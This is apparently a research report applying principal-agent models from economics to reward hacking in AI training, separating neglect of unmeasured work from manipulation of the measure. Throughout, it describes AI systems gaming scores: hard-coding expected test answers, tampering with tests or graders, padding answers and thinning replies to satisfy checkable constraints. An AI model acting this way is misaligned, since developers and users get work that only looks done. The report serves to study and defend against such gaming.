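# Distortion versus manipulation of the performance measure in reward hacking

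## Two ways a performance measure can fail

A performance measure is a number that stands in for the worth of someone's work when setting their reward. Examples include sales figures, exam grades and the share of tests that a computer program passes. Economists study such measures with principal–agent models. The principal, such as an employer or a firm that buys from a supplier, wants the work done and sets the reward. The agent does the work and chooses how to do it where the principal cannot watch. Value (V) is everything the principal wants from the work, and the performance measure (P) is what the reward depends on.

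Principals would reward V directly if they could. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a survey of the economics of incentives, assumes they cannot, because no court could enforce a contract that pays for an agent's "total contribution". Courts can enforce payment for something countable, such as units produced. In the simplest such contract, the agent gets a fixed salary plus a bonus of b for every unit of P, so b is the strength of the incentive. A large b makes the agent work hard to raise P, but the principal gains only to the extent that V rises with it.

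*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, which the management scholar Steven Kerr published in 1975 and updated in 1995, is the best-known catalogue of what can go wrong. Kerr observed that society hopes professors will teach well but rewards them almost entirely for research, so they sensibly put their time into research at their students' expense. Society also hopes that students will learn, but graduate schools and employers look at grades, so students keep files of old exams, buy term papers and plagiarise. One insurance company tried to measure how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid policyholders complained but overpaid ones mostly kept quiet, and new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr gave four causes for such results, two of which concern measurement. He argued that managers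 are fascinated by simple, quantifiable standards and that they over-reward the parts of a job that are easy to see.

Kerr put all these cases under one heading, but they are not all alike. The professor does real research that the university wants but too little teaching, whereas nobody wants the plagiarised essay.

### The trained model as agent

Developers of AI systems rely on performance measures too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer is the principal, the model takes the agent's place, and the score is P. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives typical pairs of measure and value: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores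 for competence, and unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) for working code. Reward hacking means scoring well on the rewarded measure without delivering the value it was meant to represent. In a much-cited early case, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle a group of targets that earned points without ever finishing the race.

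*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) retells the boat case and explains the parallel with employment. A reward function resembles an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every circumstance, and it is incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers cannot think of everything, and they care about some things that nobody yet knows how to express as a reward.

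The parallel with a worker has limits. A worker arrives with their own interests, which the bonus has to outweigh. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI system gets its goal from the designer, so a conflict arises only when the stated reward and the designer's true aim diverge. The model also receives nothing like a wage. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains in a footnote that a finished model receives no reward when it cheats on an evaluation, and that its behaviour there is evidence of what earned reward in training. Saying that a model "maximises P" is therefore shorthand. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) defend the shorthand with the usual economist's argument that a model of behaviour needs to predict well but need not describe the inner mechanism.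 The shorthand seems good enough for sorting kinds of failure, but it is a weaker basis for predicting how much of each kind will occur.

### Neglect and manipulation in two toy cases

Gibbons admits some embarrassment that the classic agency model "cannot even express Kerr's title". In that model the agent takes a single action, so the principal cannot reward one action, A, while hoping for another, B. Adding a second action fixes this. The agent's effort on the two actions is written a1 and a2.

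Suppose first that both actions are useful and only one of them counts:

V = a1 + a2, and P = a1.

A bonus on P, however large, gives the agent no reason to do any a2, so the principal loses whatever a2 would have contributed. This is neglect, and Kerr's professors are an example, with research as a1 and teaching as a2.

Suppose an AI agent has to fix a bug in an open-source project, with automatic tests as the measure. Here a1 is the effort that makes the tests pass, and a2 is the effort that keeps the code readable and in line with the project's conventions. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes from a widely used benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how often maintainers reject good human work. Their reasons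 included poor code quality and more serious problems, such as damage to other parts of the project. METR does not call this reward hacking, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. So the result shows that the tests leave out things maintainers want, but not that training on tests caused the agents to neglect them.

Now suppose that only one action is useful and both of them count:

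V = a1, and P = a1 + a2.

In manipulation, the bonus pays for a2 exactly as it pays for a1, so the agent puts effort into something that doesn't benefit the principal. Gibbons cites a case from the food company H.J. Heinz, where division managers earned a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers delivered steady growth by shifting shipment dates and prepaying for services, at some cost to the firm.

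In the coding counterpart, a developer asks for a function that converts dates between two formats, and the tests check five dates. Writing a working converter is a1, and writing a table of the five expected answers is a2. The table gets the same pass rate as the converter but is useless for any other date. Writing the table is manipulation, and so is changing the tests or the grader. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, calls the first special-casing and the second tampering.

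The toy case understates the harm here in one respect. Its agent takes both actions because each adds to the measure, so the principal still gets some a1. But a pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so once the table is in place, a working converter adds nothing to the score, and the agent may never write one. Gibbons also has an extreme case like this, in which value depends only on a1 and the measure only on a2, so the contract creates no value.

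The two failures can be hard to tell apart because one gap in a measure can produce both. Until 1992 the retailer Sears paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics talked customers into repairs they did not need. This was manipulation, because an unnecessary repair raises the measure and adds no value. Yet Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a similar repair shop to illustrate the neglect of unmeasured work. Completed repairs are easy to count, but the reliability of a mechanic's diagnosis is hard to observe, so diagnosis suffers. Both descriptions are right, and which one fits a particular case depends on what the agent did. A mechanic who skimps on inspections to fit in more repairs that cars really need is neglecting unmeasured work, while one who replaces a sound brake is manipulating the measure. By the same reasoning,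 the table of dates is manipulation because its only use is to raise the score, although someone could also describe it as "neglect of generality".

### Inconsistent vocabulary

The literature has no settled terms for these two failures. In *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2004) surveyed managers at car dealerships about their bonuses. They used two questions to gauge distortion, one on short-term thinking and one on cooperation, and a separate question to gauge manipulation. In the theory section, however, they describe the simple form of manipulation, where the measure responds to actions that add nothing to the firm's value, as "really a special case of distorted incentives". They distinguish this from a subtler form, in which an employee learns something after signing the contract and uses it to raise the measure when the chance comes, so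 the principal cannot know in advance how bad the damage will be.

"Gaming" is an even looser term. Gibbons uses it for exploiting the measure itself and also for exploiting the shape of a pay plan, as when an agent stops working after reaching the year's target. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, define it as exploiting an incentive scheme to the detriment of its designer's objectives. The forms they list include shifting effort away from valuable work that is hard to measure, which is neglect, and using classification rules to improve apparent performance, which is manipulation. In their formal model, the principal wants the agent to do both tasks, in balance, so gaming there means dividing effort unevenly between them and involves no useless action.

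The same work has appeared under both labels, gaming and distortion. In *A General Test of Gaming* (2004), Courty and Marschke proposed a statistical check on whether a measure loses its connection with an organisation's true goal once rewards depend on it. The published version was titled *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2008). *Testing for distortions in performance measures*, which later applied the test to corporate profit measures, treats distortion as the flaw in the measure and gaming as the agent's dysfunctional response to it. That distinction is sensible, but it does not separate neglect from manipulation.

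Writers on AI also use "reward hacking" in different senses. Thaman reserves the term for exploits aimed at the reward or the measuring mechanism, and distinguishes it from the broader "specification gaming", in which an agent satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. Wang and Huang prove a theorem about reward hacking in which the agent puts too little effort into qualities that the evaluation does not cover, without attacking the mechanism. The term therefore means something close to manipulation in Thaman's benchmark and neglect in Wang and Huang's theorem, and a reader who compared their conclusions could easily think they were about the same behaviour.

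This report uses fixed definitions to avoid most of this confusion. Distortion is any mismatch between an action's effect on the measure and its effect on value, so it includes both neglect and manipulation. Neglect means doing too little of the work that adds value but isn't measured. Manipulation means taking actions that raise the measure without adding value. Reward hacking can involve either neglect or manipulation, since both can leave a high score with the value missing. The report uses "gaming" only when discussing a paper that uses the word.

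### Why the difference matters

Neglect and manipulation need different fixes. If P records only a1 and the agent neglects a2, the principal can restore the missing incentive by adding a second measure that records a2 and carries its own bonus. For code that is already scored by tests, a reviewer might also grade readability.

The same step does little against manipulation. As long as P stays in the contract, the useless action earns as much as it did before, unless one of the new measures detects that action and penalizes it. The principal has to either protect P, so that it responds less to a2, or rely on it less by lowering b. For a coding test, protection can mean using held-out tests that the agent never sees, or hardening, which closes the routes by which an agent can reach or alter the grader or its answers.

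Each repair can sometimes help with the other failure. Gibbs and colleagues found signs that dealerships used second and third bonuses, along with supervisors' own judgement, to reduce managers' incentive to manipulate the main measure, so additional measures can help against manipulation too. A smaller b can also reduce neglect when the two actions compete for the agent's time. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example of a self-driving car, speed is easier to reward than cooperation with other drivers, so a designer may do better to reward speed less than would otherwise be best. When the actions do not compete, a smaller b does not restore the neglected work, and the agent does less of the work that is rewarded.

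Wang and Huang extend the contrast to increasingly capable AI. In their Goodhart regime, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, the agent shifts its effort within a fixed evaluation, and the principal gets better results by evaluating more. In their Campbell regime, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, the agent spends some of its resources on output that is harder to evaluate. Adding measures may then be self-defeating, because a capable agent could degrade the evaluation faster than the principal extends it. Wang and Huang present the move from one regime to the other as a conjecture with a partial argument. The Campbell regime leaves out changes to the evaluator's code, so it covers only some kinds of manipulation.

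When an AI system scores well without doing what its developers wanted, it may have left out work that the measure does not record, or it may have raised the score by actions that do no good. A developer with a limited evaluation budget needs to know which of these the system mostly did in order to decide whether to check more qualities of the work or make the existing checks harder to fool.

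## Neglect of work the measure does not record

The standard economic account of neglect comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They asked why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have a good measure of output and workers who respond strongly to bonuses. Earlier theorists had blamed risk, since a bonus tied to a noisy measure makes a worker's income uncertain. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this explained too little. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, and that a bonus for one task changes how the worker divides attention among all of them.

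Their main example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected the bonus to make teachers work harder. Critics, who preferred a fixed wage, expected teachers to drill the basic skills that standardised tests measure and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing.

### How a bonus draws effort away

Suppose a teacher puts effort a1 into basic skills, which the tests record, and a2 into creative thinking, which they don't. Both are equally tiring, so the teacher's cost depends only on the total, C(a1 + a2). Test scores are noisy, but on average P = a1. The teacher earns a salary plus b for each unit of P, and chooses a1 and a2 to make this as large as possible:

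salary + b·a1 − C(a1 + a2).

If the teacher moves an hour from creative thinking to basic skills, total hours and their cost stay the same, but pay rises by b. Each further hour moved adds another b, so the teacher keeps moving hours until none are left for creative thinking (a2 = 0). This happens for any positive b.

The same result follows from calculus. If a teacher spends time on both basic skills and creative thinking, an extra hour of either must earn exactly what it costs. An extra hour costs C′(a1 + a2) in both cases, but it earns b if spent on basic skills and nothing if spent on creative thinking, so both conditions can hold only if b = 0.

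Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are happy to work up to some point and need extra pay only to go beyond it. Up to that point, a teacher on a fixed wage has no reason to prefer one task over the other and will divide their time as the school asks. Many earlier models assumed that nobody works without a bonus, which would make a fixed wage useless.

For example, let C = ½(a1 + a2 − 1)², so the teacher willingly puts in 1 unit of effort. Let V = 2√(a1·a2), so each kind of teaching is worthless without the other. On a fixed wage, the teacher splits this effort equally between the two kinds of teaching, and V = 1. With a bonus of b = 0.5, the teacher works until the marginal cost, a1 + a2 − 1, reaches 0.5. Total effort rises to 1.5 units, but all of it goes to basic skills, so V falls to 0.

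Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general result for a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worth nothing to the homeowner without the unmeasured part, the best linear contract pays a fixed sum, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The contract has no bonus because effort moves freely between tasks and the unmeasured part is essential. Under milder assumptions, the best contract may only reduce the bonus.

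There is some field evidence that workers respond in this way. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) offered Chinese factory workers incentives for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. Workers gave up quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those with a flat-rate base salary. Workers on a piece rate already earned more by producing more, so the new incentive may have changed their behavior less.

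In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate how testing can distort behaviour with a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave students the answers to statewide tests to get a better performance rating. The example doesn't fit their model of teaching, in which teachers shift time from creative thinking to basic skills. This teacher manipulated the measure, since giving students the answers teaches them nothing.

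Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that their general framework can include an agent who manipulates accounting figures. They also point out in a footnote that, with a suitable cost of manipulation, the best bonus is exactly the same as in their model with measurement noise. So we cannot tell from weak incentives in a real contract which problem the employer was trying to avoid.

### Crowded-out work and unpaid work

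The teacher may neglect creative thinking because the bonus crowds it out, as in the derivation above, or simply because creative thinking is unpaid. A more general cost function, C(a1, a2), separates the two reasons. Let C12 be the amount by which an extra hour of basic skills raises the cost of an extra hour of creative thinking, and let C22 be the rate at which that cost rises as the teacher does more creative thinking.

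Creative thinking earns nothing, so the teacher does it only until an extra hour would start to be a burden. If a1 rises by one hour, that stopping point moves, and a2 changes by −C12/C22. When the measure is exact, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to

b = V1 − V2·C12/C22,

where V1 and V2 are the values of an extra hour of basic skills and of creative thinking. The bonus should equal what the extra hour adds, less the value of whatever it displaces. Noise in the measure makes the best bonus smaller if the teacher dislikes risk.

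If C12 is positive, work on one task makes the other more burdensome, so the bonus reduces creative thinking, and the best bonus can be negative. If C12 is zero, the bonus doesn't affect creative thinking, so the school should pay the full V1. The teacher still does too little creative thinking, because they stop when an extra hour becomes a burden, whereas the school would want them to continue until the burden equals V2. If C12 is negative, work on one task makes the other less burdensome, so paying for basic skills also increases creative thinking.

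Crowding out therefore occurs only when effort on one task makes effort on another harder or uses up a shared budget. Unpaid work can be neglected without either condition, which is why a smaller bonus helps only with crowding out. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy for crowding out is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with a strong bonus, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that the bonus doesn't draw effort away from valuable work.

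### From workers to trained models

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask result to reward design. A designer may think of "get coffee" as one task when it is two, getting coffee and avoiding harm to the people in the break room. They conclude that when other important outcomes cannot be included in the reward, designers should sometimes leave out an easily measured one altogether. They also warn that designers may not be able to optimise the parts of a task separately or one after another.

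Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the idea into a theorem about crowding out. In their model, people give a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes of the world they care about, and a resource constraint limits the levels of all the attributes together. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could still raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included one. The robot in this model has no dislike of effort, and it lowers the omitted attributes only because of the shared constraint.

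A trained model doesn't get tired either, so the worker's cost C has no obvious counterpart. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and found that promising money for correct answers had no detectable effect on performance. The reward in training can crowd out another goal only if the two compete for something other than effort, such as reply length or training steps, or conflict directly, so that satisfying the grader makes a good answer harder to write. Work that the measure does not reward can be neglected without any such competition. If a coding score ignores readability, training on it doesn't push the model towards readable code, and readability stays roughly where earlier training left it, or drifts.

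### Wang and Huang's theorem

Wang and Huang build their theorem on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model but replace the cost of effort with a fixed budget. Their five axioms are that quality has many dimensions (N), that the evaluation covers only K of them (K < N), that the agent responds to the evaluation, that the agent's resources are limited, and that the number of dimensions grows as the agent's tools combine.

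The agent in this model cares partly about the score and partly about real value. A number λ between 0 and 1 gives the weight on the score. If dimension i has true weight w and reward weight r, the agent acts as though its weight were

λ·r + (1 − λ)·w.

For a dimension that the evaluation does not cover, r is zero, so the effective weight is only (1 − λ)·w. According to Proposition 1, the agent puts too little effort into such dimensions whenever λ is above zero, however the developer trained it. Wang and Huang then divide the effective weight by the true weight to get a "distortion index", which is always 1 − λ for an uncovered dimension. They treat a high index as a warning of over-investment and a low one as a warning of under-investment, and propose that developers calculate it before deployment.

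Suppose a coding agent can work on correctness and readability, each with a true weight of 1. The score rewards correctness with a weight of 1 and ignores readability. Output in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, total effort is 1, and λ is 0.5. The effective weights are 1 for correctness and 0.5 for readability, so the agent maximises

√e1 + 0.5·√e2, with e1 + e2 = 1.

At the agent's best split, an extra bit of effort brings the same return in both dimensions, so 1/(2√e1) = 0.5/(2√e2). This gives √e1 = 2√e2, or e1 = 4·e2. The agent spends 80 percent of its effort on correctness and 20 percent on readability, while the ideal split is 50:50. Value is √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.342 instead of 1.414.

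| Weight on the score (λ) | Effort on correctness | Effort on readability | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.414 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 1.342 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 1.095 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1.000 |

So the theorem can hold while the damage is small. At λ = 0.5 the split is badly skewed, but the loss of value is only about 5 percent because the first units of effort on readability achieve the most. How much neglect matters depends on λ, and the theorem doesn't give its value for any real system.

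Parts (b) and (c) of Wang and Huang's Corollary 1, which tie the index to over- and under-supply, do not hold as stated when the budget is fixed. In the example, the index for correctness is exactly 1, which should mean it gets the right amount of effort, but it gets 80 percent instead of 50. If the reward weight on correctness were 0.8, its index would be 0.9, which should mean too little effort, but it would still get about 76 percent. With a fixed budget, the division of effort depends only on the ratio between effective weights, so effort taken from readability has to go to correctness.

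Comparing a dimension's index with 1 would work if each dimension had its own separate cost and did not compete with the others. If the ideal were again 0.5 units of effort on each, correctness would get 0.5 and readability only 0.125. Readability would be neglected because it earns too little reward, whereas Wang and Huang's axiom of limited resources produces crowding out. Developers can easily fix the mistake by comparing the indexes with one another instead. Proposition 1 still holds, because the uncovered dimensions have the lowest index as long as every covered dimension earns some reward, and under a fixed budget the dimensions with the lowest index always get too little effort.

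Wang and Huang's proof that reward hacking is inevitable covers neglect but not manipulation. This is narrower than their wording suggests, since they describe reward hacking as a structural equilibrium and "not a correctable bug". Every dimension in their model has positive value, so the agent can fail only by dividing its effort badly among useful things. A table of expected test answers has a true weight of zero, and calculating the index for it would require dividing by zero. Only their conjectures about agents that degrade their own evaluation come closer to manipulation.

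Proposition 2 extends the argument to agents that use tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred tools form 4,950, and each pair can interact in ways that affect quality. Connecting one more tool takes a roughly constant amount of engineering, but testing it with every existing tool takes more work as the number of tools grows. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of quality dimensions that the evaluation covers falls towards zero. Wang and Huang therefore predict that if the same model is given more tools, its work should get worse on qualities that nobody evaluates. They leave testing this prediction to future work.

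Proposition 2 counts every dimension equally, although many pairs of tools will rarely be used together or will hardly matter when they are. Wang and Huang also seem wrong to reject using one grader for the whole result on the grounds that a single score gives feedback in only one dimension. A single score can reward many qualities at once, and in the coding example a score with weights of 1 and 1 would lead the agent to the ideal 50:50 split. The important property is congruence, meaning how closely the score's weights match those of value.

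### Signs of neglect

If an agent has only neglected work that the measure does not record, the work that the measure does record is genuine. Code that passes the visible tests should also pass held-out tests of the same behaviour, and the shortfall should appear only when someone checks a quality that neither set of tests covers. By contrast, code that looks up the visible tests' expected answers in a table fails the held-out tests.

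Crowding out should also make the unrecorded quality worse as training on the measure proceeds. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports this decline in five configurations of small language models. The training requests included constraints that a program could check, such as a required length or keyword. The reward depended only on these constraints, so a reply that ignored the request could earn the full reward. On a separate benchmark, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while the quality of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale.

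Meeting a constraint in an otherwise empty answer is closer to neglect than to manipulation, because the user asked for the constraint and meeting it has value when it comes with a proper answer. The model is like a contractor who finishes on time but does a poor job.

The average answer from the smallest model without its thinking mode shrank from 485 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 152, so the constraints did not lower quality by taking up space. More likely, quality fell because a full answer offers more chances to break a constraint. Quality fell most on requests with constraints about individual words, which the models had found hardest to meet before training. It also fell, by 1.26 points on average, on requests whose constraints the models had already met before training, so the habit of giving thinner answers seems to have spread beyond the cases where it helped. The language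 model that graded the answers had instructions to consider depth, so some of the decline may reflect only their brevity.

If a strong incentive crowds out quality, a weaker one should restore it. Yoon and colleagues tested this roughly by increasing a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. With the largest penalty they tried, the smallest model's quality returned to its original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00, compared with 41.44 under ordinary training. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage, which protects the unmeasured work by giving up most of what the bonus would have achieved. The comparison is loose because the penalty discourages all changes, not only harmful ones.

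Adding a measure of the missing quality should also reduce neglect. Yoon and colleagues added a bonus for answers about as probable, given the request alone, as the original model's own answers. Across the five configurations, constraint satisfaction then rose to 34.64 and quality stayed level at 4.59. But when they instead gave the smallest model a bonus that increased with the probability of its text, it manipulated the added measure by writing long, repetitive answers, and quality fell to 1.91.

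Some qualities suffer because the score gives no credit for them when they matter. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that training against automatic checks can turn abstentions into confident answers. If a score gives nothing for admitting ignorance and does not penalise mistakes, guessing can only raise the score, so training discourages caution, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice.

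Work that the measure neither rewards nor penalizes should improve more slowly than the measured score, or not at all, but it should not get worse. METR's reviews of AI-written code fit this pattern more closely. Maintainers' approval rose across successive models, though probably more slowly than test scores, and the change from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly an improvement in code quality. These models differ in many ways besides any training on tests, but the comparison is evidence against the idea that raising test scores must make code less readable.

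## George Baker's model of a measure that rewards the wrong actions

Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher neglects creative thinking because the tests do not measure it. George Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied a measure that reflects the agent's work, but not in proportion to its value. He assumed, as Gibbons later did, that the principal cannot base a contract on value itself. He showed that a contract based on another measure generally falls short of the best attainable result even if the agent is risk neutral, meaning that the agent cares only about average pay, so distortion alone can make a bonus work badly.

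### Effort at the wrong moments

The model depends on the order of events. The principal first offers a salary plus b for each unit of P. Before deciding how hard to work, the agent learns something the principal does not know about the circumstances, which economists call the state of the world. A unit of effort e adds Pe to the measure and Ve to value, and both numbers vary with the state. The agent can adjust effort to each state, but the principal must set one b for all of them.

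Let effort cost the agent e²/2. The agent gains b·Pe·e from the bonus and therefore chooses e = b·Pe. Pay only moves money from one party to the other, so the best contract is the one with the largest surplus, meaning value minus the cost of effort. With E for the average over states, the expected surplus is

b·E[VePe] − ½b²·E[Pe²],

and it is largest at

b* = E[VePe] / E[Pe²].

The numerator is large when effort raises the measure and value in the same states. Suppose, for example, that there are two equally likely states:

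| | Effect of effort on P | Effect of effort on V | Effort at b = 0.8 | Ideal effort | Surplus at b = 0.8 | Best attainable surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 32 | 50 |
| State 2 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12.5 |
| Average | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 20 | 31.25 |

E[VePe] is 50 and E[Pe²] is 62.5, so b* = 0.8. On average, a unit of effort adds 7.5 to both P and V, so a principal who knew only these averages might treat P as an accurate measure of V and set b = 1, which would give a surplus of 18.75. Lowering b to 0.8 raises the surplus slightly, but whatever the bonus, the agent works twice as hard in state 2, where the work is worth half as much. If effort had affected P and V equally in each state, b* would have been 1 and the agent would have chosen the ideal effort.

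The same problem would arise for a scientist whose employer pays for patents. The scientist can see which ideas will be easy to patent, but the employer can't. Easy patents may be worth little, but every patent earns the same bonus, so the scientist spends too much time on easy ones and too little on more valuable inventions. George Baker applies his 1992 model to the gaming of performance measures. An agent can use private knowledge to work hardest where effort raises the measure most. He also applies the model to commissions on sales revenue, which give a salesperson no reason to prefer a profitable sale to an easier, unprofitable one.

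Gaming in this sense is broader than manipulation. An easy patent still has some value, and in state 2 the first 5 units of effort are worth more than they cost, so only the last 3 are wasteful. The behaviour would become manipulation if easy patents were worth nothing. Gibbs and colleagues use the 1992 model for their subtler form of manipulation, which depends on the employee's private knowledge of the circumstances. They suggest that a supervisor who learns the circumstances afterwards can use judgement to reweight the results, which reduces the employee's incentive to exploit those circumstances.

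### From states to actions

A later version of the model has several actions instead of several states. Feltham and Xie, writing in an accounting journal, published it in 1994, and George Baker used it in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002). The agent chooses a list of actions, a = (a1, a2, …). Each action has a fixed weight in value, listed in f, and a fixed weight in the measure, listed in g:

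V = f·a = f1·a1 + f2·a2 + …, and P = g·a = g1·a1 + g2·a2 + …

Both also contain random noise, which makes no difference to a risk-neutral agent. The actions cost the agent ½(a1² + a2² + …), so the agent sets each action equal to b times its weight in the measure. The surplus is then b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², where |g| is the length of g when drawn as an arrow. It is largest at

b* = (f·g)/|g|² = (|f|/|g|)·cos θ,

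where θ is the angle between the arrows f and g.

Gibbons separates this formula into scaling and alignment. Scaling, |f|/|g|, mostly reflects the choice of units. If an employer counts sales in cents instead of dollars, every weight in g becomes a hundred times larger and the best bonus per unit becomes a hundred times smaller, but the agent does the same work. Alignment, cos θ, is the congruence of the measure. It equals 1 when the weights in g are proportional to those in f, and 0 when the arrows are at right angles, in which case no bonus on P creates any surplus.

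Congruence also determines how much surplus the principal and agent lose. With the best bonus, the surplus is ½|f|²·cos² θ. If the principal could reward V itself, the agent would choose a = f and the surplus would be ½|f|². A contract on P therefore yields a fraction cos² θ of the best attainable surplus. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) derives this ratio and recommends it over George Baker's plain cosine because it measures the surplus directly.

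The two-state example fits the vector version if we treat effort in each state as a separate action. With f = (10, 5) and g = (5, 10), the cosine is 100/125 = 0.8, and its square, 0.64, equals the table's ratio of 20 to 31.25. The two versions still differ because the principal in the vector version can predict exactly what the agent will do, while the scientist's employer cannot tell which patents were easy.

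### The same index for neglect and manipulation

The vector version covers both toy cases from the start of this report. In the neglect case, V = a1 + a2 and P = a1. A bonus of b leads the agent to choose a1 = b and a2 = 0, so the surplus is b − b²/2. In the manipulation case, V = a1 and P = a1 + a2. The agent now chooses a1 = a2 = b, and because the useless action takes as much effort as the useful one, the surplus is b − b².

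| | Neglect | Manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights in value, f | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Weights in the measure, g | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Best bonus, b* | 1 | 0.5 |
| Actions at b* | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Surplus at b* | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Best attainable surplus | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share kept, cos² θ | 50% | 50% |

Each contract keeps half of what was attainable. The shares are equal because swapping value and measure turns the neglect case into the manipulation case without changing the cosine of the angle between f and g. A principal who knows only that a measure has a congruence of 0.71 therefore cannot tell whether the agent will leave out useful work or do useless work.

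The best bonus, b*, does differ between the two failures. Under neglect, the principal should pay the full value of a1, since the bonus induces no other work. Under manipulation, each unit of useful work comes with a unit of useless work, so the principal should pay half as much. But we can't identify the failure from b* either, because b* depends on the units of the performance measure. If the manipulable measure were P = ½a1 + ½a2, its best bonus would be 1, the same as under neglect, and the agent would behave as it did under the original manipulable measure.

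The practical danger is setting b too high. A principal who assumes that a unit of P is worth a unit of V would pay b = 1, which is the best bonus under neglect but eliminates the entire surplus under manipulation. At b = 1.5, the surplus is 0.375 under neglect and −0.75 under manipulation. Manipulation is no more sensitive to a proportional mistake, since doubling the best bonus reduces the surplus to zero in both cases. But under manipulation, the obvious starting point of paying what the measured work appears to be worth is already double the best bonus.

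In the manipulation case V equals b, so value keeps rising with the bonus, and the whole loss is the cost of useless effort, for which an employer has to compensate a worker. A trained model needs no such compensation, so if an AI system merely added the useless action to the useful one, its developer would lose little beyond computing costs. The serious losses come when manipulation replaces real work, as when the table of expected answers replaces a date converter, or when it does harm.

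George Baker's vector model can represent harmful actions, because weights in f can be negative. Wang and Huang give the example of an AI model that pads its answers because evaluation scores rise with length, although the principal values conciseness. Their model cannot represent this harm, because all its weights are positive. In Baker's model, if padding does as much harm as real content does good, then f = (1, −1), and if the score rewards both equally, then g = (1, 1). So f·g = 0, and the best bonus is zero. Wang and Huang's example of sycophancy is closer to the patents example. Users' satisfaction and factual accuracy both have value, but the reward gives satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy.

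### Correlation with value

Gibbons credits George Baker's *The Use of Performance Measures in Incentive Contracting* (2000) with clarifying that a measure can correlate with value and still reward the wrong actions. For example, a company's accounting earnings and share price may move together because the business cycle affects both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the share price also reflects long-run ones, so a bonus based on earnings leads managers to ignore the long run.

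In an extreme case, V = a1 + ε and P = a2 + ε, where ε is the state of the economy. As long as workers on fixed salaries keep their actions constant, P and V are perfectly correlated. Yet f = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1), so a bonus on P induces only useless work. In the opposite case, P is a1 plus a lot of unrelated noise. Its correlation with V may be close to zero, but the measure is perfectly congruent, and a risk-neutral agent paid b = 1 takes exactly the right actions. Wang and Huang summarise the 1992 paper as a result about measures that "imperfectly correlate with true objectives". This is accurate only if the correlation is between the effects of effort on P and on V, not between P and V themselves.

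The same reasoning explains how a measure can be informative until someone attaches a reward to it. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) reports George Baker's example of a school system that gives standardised tests but does not use the scores to motivate teachers. If it did, teachers would teach to the test, which raises scores without serving the school's real objective. As long as nobody teaches to the test, the scores may track learning well, but that past correlation does not show how drilling would affect them.

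Kaarbøe and Olsen add that removing the bonus may not remove the incentive. Good scores can make a teacher look talented and lead to later raises, or administrators may use them to assign teachers to classes. The effective b can therefore be positive in a school that pays no bonus.

Noise does matter if the agent dislikes risk. Let r be the strength of this dislike and σ² the variance of the noise in P. The best bonus becomes

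b* = (f·g)/(|g|² + rσ²).

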